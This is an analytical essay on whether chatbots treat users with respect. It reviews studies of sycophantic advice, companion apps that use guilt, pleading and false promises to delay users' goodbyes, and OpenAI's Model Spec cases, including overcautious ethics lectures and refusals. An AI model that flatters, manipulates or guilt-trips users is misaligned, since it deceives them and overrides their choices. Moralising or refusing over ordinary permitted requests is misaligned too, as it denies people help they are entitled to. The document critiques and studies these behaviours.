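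Newer models still flatter users. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on conflicts from the same forum. They used both the ordinary apps and the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. Counting four kinds of flattery together, they found it in 82 per cent of ChatGPT's replies in the app and 64 per cent through the programming interface. The figures were 64 and 45 per cent for Claude, and 57 and 47 per cent for Gemini. Only DeepSeek flattered less in the app. Most published tests may therefore underestimate how much flattery the public gets. The totals include some replies that were merely tactful, because the researchers counted softened criticism as flattery.

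Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports much lower figures, using real conversations and a stricter definition. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of personal-guidance conversations, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. The company then trained its next models on invented relationship problems. In a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

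### Could the user agree to this?

Flattery that makes people less willing to apologise is bad advice, but a well-meaning friend can give bad advice too. The more serious charge is that the system treats the man merely as a means, which Kant's formula forbids.

If the flattering reply came with a note saying, "We chose this answer because people in your position rate it highly, whether or not it is true," the man would no longer have any reason to take it as evidence about his brother. He would learn that the system had not been working on the question he asked. Like Kant's lender, he could not have consented to this. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These people valued the replies for a quality the replies lacked, so it is hard to say that they had agreed to what they were getting.

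The AI label made no difference to the effect of flattery, but this doesn't show that the note would probably make none either, because the label disclosed who had written the reply, not why it took the reader's side. The test is also whether the man could accept the treatment, not whether he could resist it. Even if he still felt vindicated after reading the note, as people can enjoy a salesman's compliments while knowing what they are for, this would show only that he is easily influenced.

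He could accept some flattery. If he writes, "I know I was wrong, but say something nice about me before I ring him," a compliment is what he asked for. A clause in the terms of service is no substitute for such a request. He may learn from it that the company trains its models on ratings, but not that this is why the chatbot has just taken his side.

Another test, from Pettit, is whether the reply works through the man's own judgement by offering him reasons. The flattering reply does seem to offer one, that he needed an evening to himself. But if training favoured that reason because it pleases people, the reply would have included it whether or not it was a good one. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which is what the man most needs in order to judge for himself.

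An evaluator can check this by changing the facts while keeping the user's wishes the same. Klem and Peters did something close to this with 1,000 conflicts in which Reddit had found one side at fault. They had each side tell the story in turn and asked the models for a verdict. DeepSeek's API returned a not-at-fault verdict to both sides in 82 per cent of the conflicts, and its app did so in 43 per cent. A person who gets such a verdict learns nothing about the quarrel, since the other side would have got the same one.

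It is less clear who is treating users this way. On the attitude view, a model can use people only if it has purposes, and it may have none. OpenAI does have purposes, but it didn't intend the flattery and withdrew the update within days. That looks more like carelessness than exploitation. The company was careless in taking people's approval as proof that it was serving them well, and it acknowledged that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

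A company that knows about the flattery and keeps it has less excuse. The Decoder reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, said developers deliberately trained a model to flatter users after people took offence at honest assessments of their personalities. Sparing people's feelings is a better motive than keeping them as customers, but it still means deciding for them, without telling them, that they can't bear the truth.

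### Approval, welfare and claims

A developer that wants to avoid the charge has to reconsider what training should increase. Suppose the chatbot can choose between three replies to the man. The second is made up, but it would frighten him into apologising tonight, which would do him a lot of good.

| Reply | How he would rate it | Effect on his life | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You needed an evening to yourself. He should understand." | High | Bad | No |
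| "Most brothers never recover from this unless you apologise within a day." | Low | Very good | No |
| "I think the lie hurt him more than the dinner did." | Medium | Good | Yes |

A system that maximizes approval picks the flattering reply. This design went wrong at OpenAI. Systems that maximize time spent, such as a companion app built to prolong conversations, have a similar design.

A system that maximizes the user's welfare picks the second. In most situations this design would be much better than the first, because the truth is usually good for people. Cheng and colleagues recommend something like it, urging developers to look beyond short-term satisfaction to long-term social outcomes. After the episode, OpenAI made a more modest promise to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help users who regret a flattering reply a week later, but not those who never find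 out that it misled them.

Welfare is also hard to score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an automated judge grade a small model's replies during training, using instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it, but it shows that rewarding kindness can end up rewarding agreement. Correcting too strongly for this can make a model over-critical. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports both how sycophantic and how over-critical its models are, so that readers can see the trade-off. It also warns that its results don't establish what the best response to a user is.

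Better measurement wouldn't remove the main objection. Even with a perfect measure of welfare, the system would tell the man the invented fact whenever that worked best. It would treat his beliefs as one more thing to adjust to get a good result. He might be grateful afterwards, but he couldn't have agreed to the method at the time. So the second design still treats the user as a target. The wrong is less serious because the system is aiming at his good rather than the company's. A doctor who lies to patients to get them to take their pills does the same wrong, and patients now generally expect doctors not to do that.

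A defender of the welfare design could reply that being deceived is itself bad for people, even if they never discover it. If the system counts deception as a harm, the invented fact scores lower, perhaps lower than the honest reply. But the system will still deceive the man whenever the expected benefit outweighs that harm.

The third design treats the user's claims as limits on what the system may maximize. The man has a claim not to be misled, to get the relevant facts when he asks for them, and to decide for himself what to do. The developer can train the system to choose, from the replies that satisfy these claims, the most helpful one or even the one the man will like best. The system could tell him about the lie as gently as honesty allows. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and held that they reflect the Kantian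 principle that people are ends and not merely means.

A limit differs from a penalty because it would give a lie a probability of zero, however high its reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. In the worked example, the penalty would be 0.405, and the chatbot would go back to flattering half the time. This would usefully reduce the damage that training does, but it would not protect any particular user. A larger penalty would help more, but a lie with a high enough reward could still outweigh it. If a lie scored 1.405 more than the truth and the penalty for lying were 1, the remaining gap would be 0.405 and, by the training formula, the chatbot would lie 98 per cent of the time.

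*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) gives a technical reason for favouring prohibitions over preferences. It argues that people comparing two replies inevitably mix up quality with agreement, and that no amount of preference data can fix this. Results from Community Alignment suggest that this claim is too strong, since a different way of collecting comparisons almost removed the bias towards agreement. But even perfect data about what people like would not establish what they are owed, because if 95 per cent of users preferred a comforting lie, the other 5 per cent would still have a claim to the truth.

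These limits express respect for the user only if they are claims that he can press or waive. If he tells the chatbot that he doesn't want to hear about his brother's feelings tonight, it should leave them out. In the welfare design, the system would treat his request as further evidence about what is good for him, and could override it. Darwall describes a man who never steps on anyone's feet but recognises nobody's authority to demand this of him. A company that kept its chatbot honest only because honesty brought customers back would resemble him.

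The third design has drawbacks too. If a lie would stop someone from harming himself tonight, many people would want the chatbot to tell it. A developer could write in an exception for emergencies without trading honesty against other goals everywhere else, but someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency. It is also often unclear whether a reply breaks a limit. Leaving out the brother's point of view may be tactful or misleading, depending on what the man already understands. A model has to learn to tell the difference through training.

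### Can any trained system escape the charge?

Training always pushes up some score, even when the aim is honesty. To make Claude less sycophantic, Anthropic had it write two replies to each invented problem, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. If every trained system is optimized, every user may seem to be a target.

Users are optimization targets only if the score depends on their reactions. Anthropic's grader judged the replies without using any real user's reactions, so users weren't the targets. Similarly, an examiner learning to mark accurately is trained on the quality of her marks, which doesn't make her students targets. The comparison fails if the grader has learned from people's preferences to mistake agreement for quality. To check for this, a developer would have to test the grader on cases where the agreeable reply is wrong.

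Users' reactions can also influence which model a company releases. The company may train several versions without using any ratings, try them out on the public, and release the one people like best. This selects for approval, just as drafting six replies and sending the most popular one does. OpenAI's trial with users worked this way when it tipped the decision towards release. A developer that wants to keep approval out of training therefore also has to limit how much approval affects which model it releases.

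Flattery and targeting can also occur separately. The models that Yang and colleagues studied were already sycophantic after learning to imitate example replies, before any training on preferences. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often when a profile of the user came directly before the question, without any further training. A user flattered for these reasons still gets poor advice that fails to give his judgement what it needs, but no one has tuned the system to his reactions. Conversely, a model trained on ratings from people who value frankness might be frank. The charge of treating users merely as means is strongest when flattery and targeting occur together.

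So a trained system can escape the charge, but its developer can't show this by describing its good intentions or its training method. The best evidence comes from conversations in which winning the user's approval conflicts with what the system owes him. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of guidance conversations in which the user didn't push back, and in 18 per cent when he did. A good adviser should reconsider when someone pushes back with new facts, but the grader was checking for excessive agreement, so the doubling suggests that displeasure alone had some influence. If the man replies that the chatbot is wrong and that his brother always does this, it should ask what happened the other times.

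## A companion app that delays the user's goodbye

Flattery gives people a reason to come back to a chatbot, and some companies also make it harder to leave. Companion apps are chatbots sold as friends or romantic partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when a conversation lasts longer. Users can be very attached to these apps. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), about half of the people who use Replika, one of the best-known apps, have a romantic relationship with their companion.

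*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users say goodbye. Users can close the app without doing so, but in three collections of chatbot conversations, between 11 and 23 per cent of conversations included a farewell, and among some of the longest conversations, more than half did. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the app can still reply.

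### How the apps reply

The researchers tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion, and then send a prewritten farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to support mental health, produced no such replies, so it is possible to build a companion app that doesn't manipulate users when they say goodbye.

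To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average stay after the reply | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A friendly goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
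| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
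| Restraint | Jessie grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignoring the farewell | Not tested | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent, apparently because some replies used two tactics. All five tactics kept people chatting significantly longer than the friendly goodbye did. The paper's headline figure of 14 is the increase in messages after the "one more thing" reply. That reply extended conversations by less than a minute and a half.

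People's ratings suggest that "one more thing" kept them talking by making them curious, while the other replies made some people angry enough to write back. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, though fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot gave them little to feel guilty about. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. Even after "I need you", more than half answered courteously, and one person told the chatbot to take care of itself too.

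In a further experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. In another, people said how they would react to each reply from an imaginary app. "I need you" and the grabbed arm made them much more willing to quit the app and warn others about it, but "one more thing" made no measurable difference. A company that tracked both usage and complaints would therefore have good reason to choose the tactic that users object to least.

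Yet in the real apps that tactic was only the fourth most common. If the companies had carefully tuned the apps' replies to keep people from leaving, we would expect to see it more often. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' instructions or something nobody planned.

### A claim without standing

"You're leaving already?" is a request for the user to justify leaving. Darwall would call it a second-personal claim, which gives her a reason to stay or explain only if the speaker has the standing to make it. Friends often have that standing. If you cook dinner for a friend and he gets up to leave after ten minutes, you can reasonably ask him why, because he accepted the invitation and you gave up your evening. He could ask you the same if you sent him home early.

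A chatbot has given up nothing for the user, and the company behind it is entitled to her subscription fee but not to more of her time. If the app displayed the message "Please stay, because we would like to show you more advertisements", few people would feel obliged to answer. The companion's reply serves the same interest but is worded as if it came from somebody who will miss her. It may well stop working once she sees this. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary for a later talk, De Freitas (2026) reports that people are less likely to stay out of curiosity when they notice an intent to manipulate them. People who say such an app treats users merely as means are objecting to a method that depends on users not noticing it.

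The farewell is also a second-personal act. The user is announcing a decision she has the authority to make without anyone's permission. A chatbot that replies "No, you're not going" denies her that authority, even though it can't physically stop her from leaving. Ignoring her goodbye also denies it, but less openly.

"I need you" appeals to her sympathy, not to a right. It gives her a reason to stay only if the app does need her. The apps produced replies like this after four messages from a stranger, so it is hard to believe the need was real. "One more thing", the most effective tactic, makes no claim on her. If the app has nothing to tell her, the reply misrepresents what she will get by staying, which Pettit would count as interfering with her choice. This tactic therefore wrongs her by deceiving her, and Darwall's account of standing explains only the others.

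Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026), in *Missing the human in AI*, object to companion apps more generally. They used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in 2023 and kept journals. One of them stayed for half an hour after her partner called her to dinner, although she wasn't enjoying it, because she wanted to see what the chatbot would write next. She also began to feel sorry for it and bought it some jeans. They argue that such an app dehumanises its users by inviting or demanding their emotion and attention where "reciprocity is structurally impossible", so that users offer real care and get an imitation in return. They add that people who get used to this may expect less of love and friendship, and may treat other people worse.

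Their journals describe three sceptical academics and an old model, so they are better evidence that the pull exists than of how strong it usually is. The argument also seems too broad, since a diary can't reciprocate either and nobody thinks that writing in one is dehumanising. But the app, unlike a diary, asks users why they are leaving. The objection is much more convincing against demanding attention than against inviting it, and most of it wouldn't apply to an app that let its users go.

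### Can an app give love?

In Honneth's theory, love supports self-confidence. Anderson (1996), in *Translator's Introduction to Axel Honneth, The Struggle for Recognition*, explains this as the ability to express needs and desires without fearing that others will abandon you for it. Honneth bases the idea on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's account of infancy. At first a parent adapts almost completely to the baby's needs. Later the parent adapts less, and the child learns to recognise its needs as its own and to ask for things without taking every delay as a threat. This requires the parent and child to become separate people.

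Companion apps adapt well to their users. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun relationships with AI partners as young adults, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman felt that her companion cared because it brought up small things she had mentioned days earlier. But a companion has no life of its own, so the user never has to share it.

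When a companion protests at being left, the user ends up calming the fear that love is supposed to relieve. Another participant told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did. A third tried to break up with a companion on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. Another user had based this companion on a mentally ill character from a book, so the company may not have intended the threat. The threat still frightened her so much that she is afraid to try such a relationship again. The researchers found their participants partly through online forums and public posts, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are.

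*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This may be partly because the keenest users both invite romance and talk longer.

A better app would let people leave when they say goodbye, remember what matters to them, and encourage them to see their friends. On the conduct view, this might be enough for respect, but love seems to require caring about the person too. A bank clerk who treats you fairly owes you nothing more, whereas a husband who behaved perfectly for thirty years without caring about his wife would have deceived her about what mattered most. People want love because they want to matter to somebody, and they value kind treatment partly as evidence that they do. If nothing in the app cares about the user, it can't love her,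 though it can still comfort her.

Even if a system did care about its users, it would still have an owner. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind Replika, removed the app's erotic role-play, and some users grieved. In March it let users who had joined before February go back to the earlier version. It is hard to regard a partner's affection as the partner's own when a company can remove it for all users and then restore it for some.

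### Praise that serves someone else

Recognition theorists mostly worry about people who don't get recognition. In a 2004 essay, Honneth asks whether recognition can also keep people subordinate. He calls recognition ideological when it makes people willing to fill a role that serves somebody else. Slave owners praised slaves for their obedience, churches and parliaments praised the good housewife, and nations praised the brave soldier. The praise could give people real pride, and it got them to do what others wanted without force.

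Such praise is much easier to identify a century later than at the time. A woman may have gained some self-esteem from being admired as a mother, even while others kept her out of paid work. Honneth suggests comparing what people are promised with what they get, because recognition has to show in how others act as well as in what they say. An employer who calls his staff "entrepreneurs" but gives them more risk and no more independence has not recognized them in practice.

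Companion apps fit this description in some ways. A companion may tell the user that she is the most important person in its life and that it depends on her, and she may accept the duties that go with this. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants came to think that her companion might need company more than she did, because it could feel alive only while they talked. The app's maker gets the user's time and perhaps her subscription. The user also gets less than she is promised. Replika's website describes a companion who is "always on your side", but Monti and colleagues report that new users have to click past a notice that it can't help them in a crisis.

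In other ways, Honneth's concept of ideological recognition fits companion apps poorly. His examples are roles that a whole society admired and that people could seldom leave. Hardly anyone admires devotion to a chatbot, and users can delete the app, though some find this difficult. Honneth also holds that affirming someone counts as recognition only if that is the main purpose. If I praise your mind because I want a regular chess partner, my main purpose is to play chess. By this standard, a company that has its companions praise users in order to keep them isn't recognising them, even ideologically. The concept describes the praise's effect on some users better than what the company gives them, and it hardly applies to an app that says something kind and then says goodbye.

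Honneth admits that it is very hard for an observer to call praise ideological while the people who receive it have no complaint. So what companion app users think matters a good deal.

### What users say helps them

Jacobs (2024), in *Digital loneliness*, argues that loneliness is a sign of something wrong in how people recognise each other. Others may overlook the lonely person or value her only for her usefulness. Jacobs thinks a companion chatbot gives her a perfect illusion of the recognition she lacks, and so tends to keep her lonely. A chatbot doesn't give anyone the human relationships they are missing, but we need experiments to find out whether its users stay lonely. Jacobs presents that claim as a suspicion.

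The results on loneliness are mixed so far. In earlier research with Stefano Puntoni, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. Some of their participants talked to one for 15 minutes a day for a week. In a four-week trial of 981 people, published in 2025 by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, people who used a chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier. But the researchers had not assigned people to heavy or light use, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. We can't infer much from either result about someone who has had the same companion for three years.

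Many users know that they are talking to an AI. One woman whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed felt lonely while travelling and sent her companion a photo. It recommended a nearby restaurant and later said that it had eaten there on a business trip. She knew the trip was invented, but for that moment she no longer felt alone. A man said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that her wish to cook for him still moved him deeply. *Ritual interdependencies and posthuman intimacy*, a doctoral thesis, also describes users who work to maintain the illusion of a relationship while knowing what the AI is. People become absorbed in novels in much the same way, and we don't usually think of them as deceived.

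In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, Leuenberger (2026) sees both benefits and risks. A person can tell a companion about something shameful, or repeat a worry that would exhaust a friend, and may come to understand herself better. She can also try out a side of herself that she wouldn't yet show to anyone. The risks come largely from the same features. A companion that rarely objects may let a cruel user think his behaviour is acceptable, and it has only the information he chooses to give it. Leuenberger suggests that users should be able to adjust how agreeable their companion is. She also points out that people with AI partners often face shame and stigma, which makes it harder for them to feel at ease with who they are.

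Critics can add to that stigma. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, an autistic man, said that his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Lingle takes respect to be trying to see things as the other person sees them. A critic who replies that the man only thinks so, without asking what his days are like, hasn't tried to do that. The man could be mistaken about what is good for him, but he knows much more about his own life than the critic does, and it would take good evidence to overrule him.

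Taking users seriously also means listening to their complaints. After the experiment with Jessie, some participants described the chatbot on Reddit as "clingy" and "possessive", and one said it was like a former girlfriend who had threatened suicide. The woman with the restaurant told her companion that she disliked how it turned every subject to sex, but it kept doing so. These people had agreed to talk to a companion, and some to a make-believe romance, but not to everything the companion did.

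Some users might want a jealous character. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, counts guilt-inducing language as a fault but makes special provision for users who have asked for a companion. That seems right if the provision is narrow, because asking for a friend doesn't mean asking to be made to feel guilty. People who act out a scene together usually agree on a way to stop it, and everyone drops their character when someone uses it. A plain goodbye should work the same way. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), which deals with teenagers, recommends that users be able to leave "without guilt or emotional pressure".

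### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must state clearly that it is an AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for handling talk of suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the app must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and the operator must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

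None of these rules forbids a companion from answering a goodbye with "You're leaving already?" An early draft of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent companions from encouraging more use, but legislators removed that part. The conversations with Jessie lasted 15 minutes, so a conversation like them would end long before the break reminder. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires that adults also be reminded that the companion isn't human, but it doesn't address farewells either.

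Most of the hundreds of chatbot bills that American state legislators have introduced in the past two years also rely on disclosure. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) cites Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who says this approach misunderstands the problem because very few users think they are talking to a person. The experiment with Jessie supports her view, since participants knew Jessie was an AI and many were still too polite to leave without a word.

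Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It covers both systems designed to distort behaviour and systems that have that effect. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

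De Freitas and colleagues think that the farewell tactics match the Act's description of manipulation. The tactics may well match the part about technique, but the description also includes significant harm, and 80 extra seconds in a chat hardly qualifies. A regulator would probably need evidence of worse harm, such as a vulnerable user becoming dependent on the app after months of such replies.

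Ordinary consumer law sets a lower bar, because a regulator doesn't have to prove significant harm. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. A regulator could therefore try to use the directive against a companion app that falsely promises "one more thing".

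## Written rules for treating users with respect

Consumer law may stop an app from lying about "one more thing", but no law covers most of the small ways a chatbot can be condescending, pushy or dismissive. Some researchers and developers have written rules to cover these. The rules mostly describe conduct, because a designer can specify what a system should do in a conversation but can hardly require it to care.

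### Duties owed in conversation

*Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2022) argues that designers who aim only at fairness can miss disrespect, because a system can treat every group equally badly. The paper mentions a satire by Os Keyes and colleagues in which engineers remove the bias from an algorithm that picks old people to turn into food.

Seymour and his co-authors collect many philosophical ideas of respect, two of which seem to have opposite implications for designers. The Kantian idea is that users are rational agents who decide for themselves, so a system may not try to override a user who explicitly rejects its recommendation, even if its designers think she is mistaken about her own interests. The philosopher Robin Dillon's "care respect" means responding to people's particular needs and promoting their well-being. A designer could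 take this as permission to pursue what a user needs against her stated wishes. Seymour and colleagues add that supporters of care respect think people who depend on each other can't just leave each other alone, but don't favour paternalism as such.

The Kantian claim rules out overriding a person's choice, but a doctor can tell a patient that he is making a mistake without overriding anything. The claim also applies only once the user has made a choice, and often she has told the system very little. When she has, the paper's remarks about unwanted help are more useful. A stranger who takes a visually impaired man's arm without asking may mean well, but he has assumed that needing help is the same as wanting it. Software can also impose unwanted help, by forcing a tutorial on someone who would rather work things out alone.

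Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, turn respect into a list of duties. They think developers focus too much on whether a text is helpful, honest and harmless, and too little on how it affects a particular person. A fitness app might write, "You took 0 steps today! Well done!" The words are polite, but someone who spent the day in bed with a bad back would probably feel mocked. They sort the duties into three classes, according to what the system should affirm in the user.

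| The user's | The system should | The system should not |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Let users weigh their options, ask questions and negotiate how it helps them | Manipulate them, act for them without permission, or reduce them to a label |
| Competence | Explain what it can do and what each choice involves, in clear and polite language | Give extra help before they ask, or use baby talk, overfamiliar language or heavy jargon unless they want it |
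| Self-worth | Remember subjects that are painful for them, and give every user the same individual attention | Brush off what they say, encourage harmful behaviour, or say sorry without learning from the mistake |

The rule about saying sorry would have allowed Copilot to apologize for the $130 mistake only if Copilot could do something to avoid repeating it.

Some of the duties conflict. A system that remembers a user's eating disorder can avoid suggesting a diet to her, but it has to keep a record of the disorder, and Alberts and her co-authors point out that people can feel objectified just by being watched. Explaining what a choice involves can also conflict with waiting until the user asks for an explanation. Alberts and her co-authors offer the duties as prompts for designers and not as fixed instructions, so these conflicts don't refute the list, but a designer still has to decide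 which duty takes priority.

They base the duties on psychology. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's research suggests that people do better when they feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. This avoids long disputes about human dignity and gives designers something to measure. But they would largely be measuring how people feel, and a skilful manipulator leaves his victim feeling free. The man who lied to his brother would also feel more competent after hearing that he had done nothing wrong.

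The list of rules is better than its foundation in well-being because it forbids manipulation whether or not the user notices. If well-being were the only reason for this rule, the rule would allow exceptions, as the welfare design for advice does.

Alberts and colleagues take what they call a behavioural approach, which is close to the conduct view. They contrast it with the philosopher Dina Babushkina's position that a robot can be respectful only by revealing the attitudes of the people behind it. They reply that designers can't fully control what a language model writes, and that users may feel disrespected whatever anyone intended. The first point doesn't relieve the designers of responsibility. The clinic in Hamm hadn't chosen its chatbot's words either, and the court still treated them as the clinic's conduct. The second point is a good reason to judge a system by its behaviour, but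 it leaves open whether the disrespect is the system's or the company's.

### Who can overrule whom

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI first published it in 2024 and has revised it several times, and the current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now have to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The Spec therefore starts from five values. It asks models to be faithful to what people intend, to keep harm low, to be honest and open, to support people's ability to decide for themselves, and to act with care.

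Much of OpenAI's Model Spec is about authority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a "chain of command" in which OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of the deployer (which OpenAI calls the "developer"), and then those of the user. Each rule also has a level that determines who can change it. Nobody outside OpenAI can change the hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb. The other rules are defaults, which the model follows until someone asks for something different. For example, the model should not be abusive by default, but if a user asks it to insult her for fun, it should normally do so.

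Defaults about tone can shift with the mood of a conversation, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI reasons that a user who wants a different view of the facts should have to ask for it, so that the change is visible. The Spec also has a default against sycophancy, so a user who merely sounds hurt should get a gentler answer that is just as accurate.

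If respect is a set of claims that people can press or waive, this arrangement is sensible. The woman who asks for insults gives up a protection that exists for her benefit. But deployers can also override defaults, and they rank above users. If a company's instructions remove a user's protection against one-sided answers, she hasn't waived it and may not know it is gone. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose. That promise covers OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, so people who use the same model in another company's app have less protection.

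OpenAI gives a respectful reason for having a chain of command. If it trained models to obey only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be settling moral questions for everybody. It also has more self-interested reasons. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as a goal. This is a legitimate aim for a business, but it means users can't always tell whether a chatbot's warning is there to protect them or OpenAI.

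### The tobacco company

In March, OpenAI illustrated its approach with the example of a user who asks for help writing a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan and mention that the industry is competitive and heavily regulated. It violates OpenAI's Model Spec if it insists on discussing the ethical questions first.

Like the companion app's "You're leaving already?", the second reply asks the user to justify a decision to a system that has no standing to demand a justification. It also implies that he has never considered whether selling cigarettes is wrong, which is unlikely in someone about to invest in them. If a bank manager refused him a loan on principle, he could argue with her or respect her for it, but a chatbot's list of ethical questions gives him no such person to answer.

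But the example is easier than it looks, because a tobacco company mostly harms its customers rather than its founder, so paternalism isn't the issue. The World Health Organization estimates that tobacco kills up to half of the users who don't quit, and a chatbot owes those people recognition respect too. OpenAI can reply that adults may lawfully buy cigarettes, that governments regulate how companies sell them, and that withholding an ordinary business plan would hardly save anyone. This reply is convincing for the plan, but it would be much less so if the man asked how to make the brand attractive to fifteen-year-olds.

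Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI, makes a related complaint about the October version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases.

### A dangerous walk, with no warnings

In a more difficult case, a 45-year-old woman plans to walk alone for four days across the Cairngorms, a Scottish mountain range, in February. She asks a chatbot for a route and a kit list, and adds, "No warnings, please. Everyone has already told me not to go alone." The walk is legal, and the main risk is to her. But on the second day, the best route fords a river that can become impassable within hours if the snow melts, and nothing she has written suggests she knows this.

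| Reply | Her choice | Honesty | Concern for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal to help with solo winter walks | She can still go, but without help | Honest, if it gives the real reason | Doubtful, as she may go with a worse plan |
| The route, after a page on the dangers of going alone | Ignores what she asked | Honest | Repeats what she has heard |
| The route, with no mention of the river's danger | Follows her words exactly | Misleading by omission | None |
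| An easier route, presented as the best one | Overrides her | Deceptive | Strong |
| The route, with the ford marked and a way round it | Leaves it to her | Honest | Strong |

The last reply is the best, but it includes something she might call a warning. Alberts and colleagues' duties conflict here, because the system should explain what may affect her choices but also wait for her to request an explanation. One way to reconcile the two is to consider what she already knows. She has heard about the risk of going alone and has made up her mind, so repeating it can only put pressure on her. But she has never heard of the river, so she can't have made up her mind about it. Someone who asks for a route also very likely wants to know about any part she may not be able to cross.

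She can still refuse this information. If she says she'll study the map for hazards herself, the chatbot should leave them out, since she now knows roughly what she is declining. But she has no authority to waive other people's claims. If she goes missing, volunteers from a mountain rescue team will go out in the same weather to look for her, so a line in the kit list about leaving her route with a friend is partly for their sake.

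The Model Spec leads to much the same reply. No hard rule seems to forbid helping her, and her instruction sets the tone. The model should still be truthful by default, because "no warnings" isn't a request to be misled. In the passages of the October version that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a consequence she has overlooked. The model can raise these, as it might with someone about to send an angry email, but it must then leave the decision to her and not treat its guess about what she would eventually decide as her decision. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model does this when it passes off the easier route as the best one, which is the most protective reply in the table and probably the least respectful.

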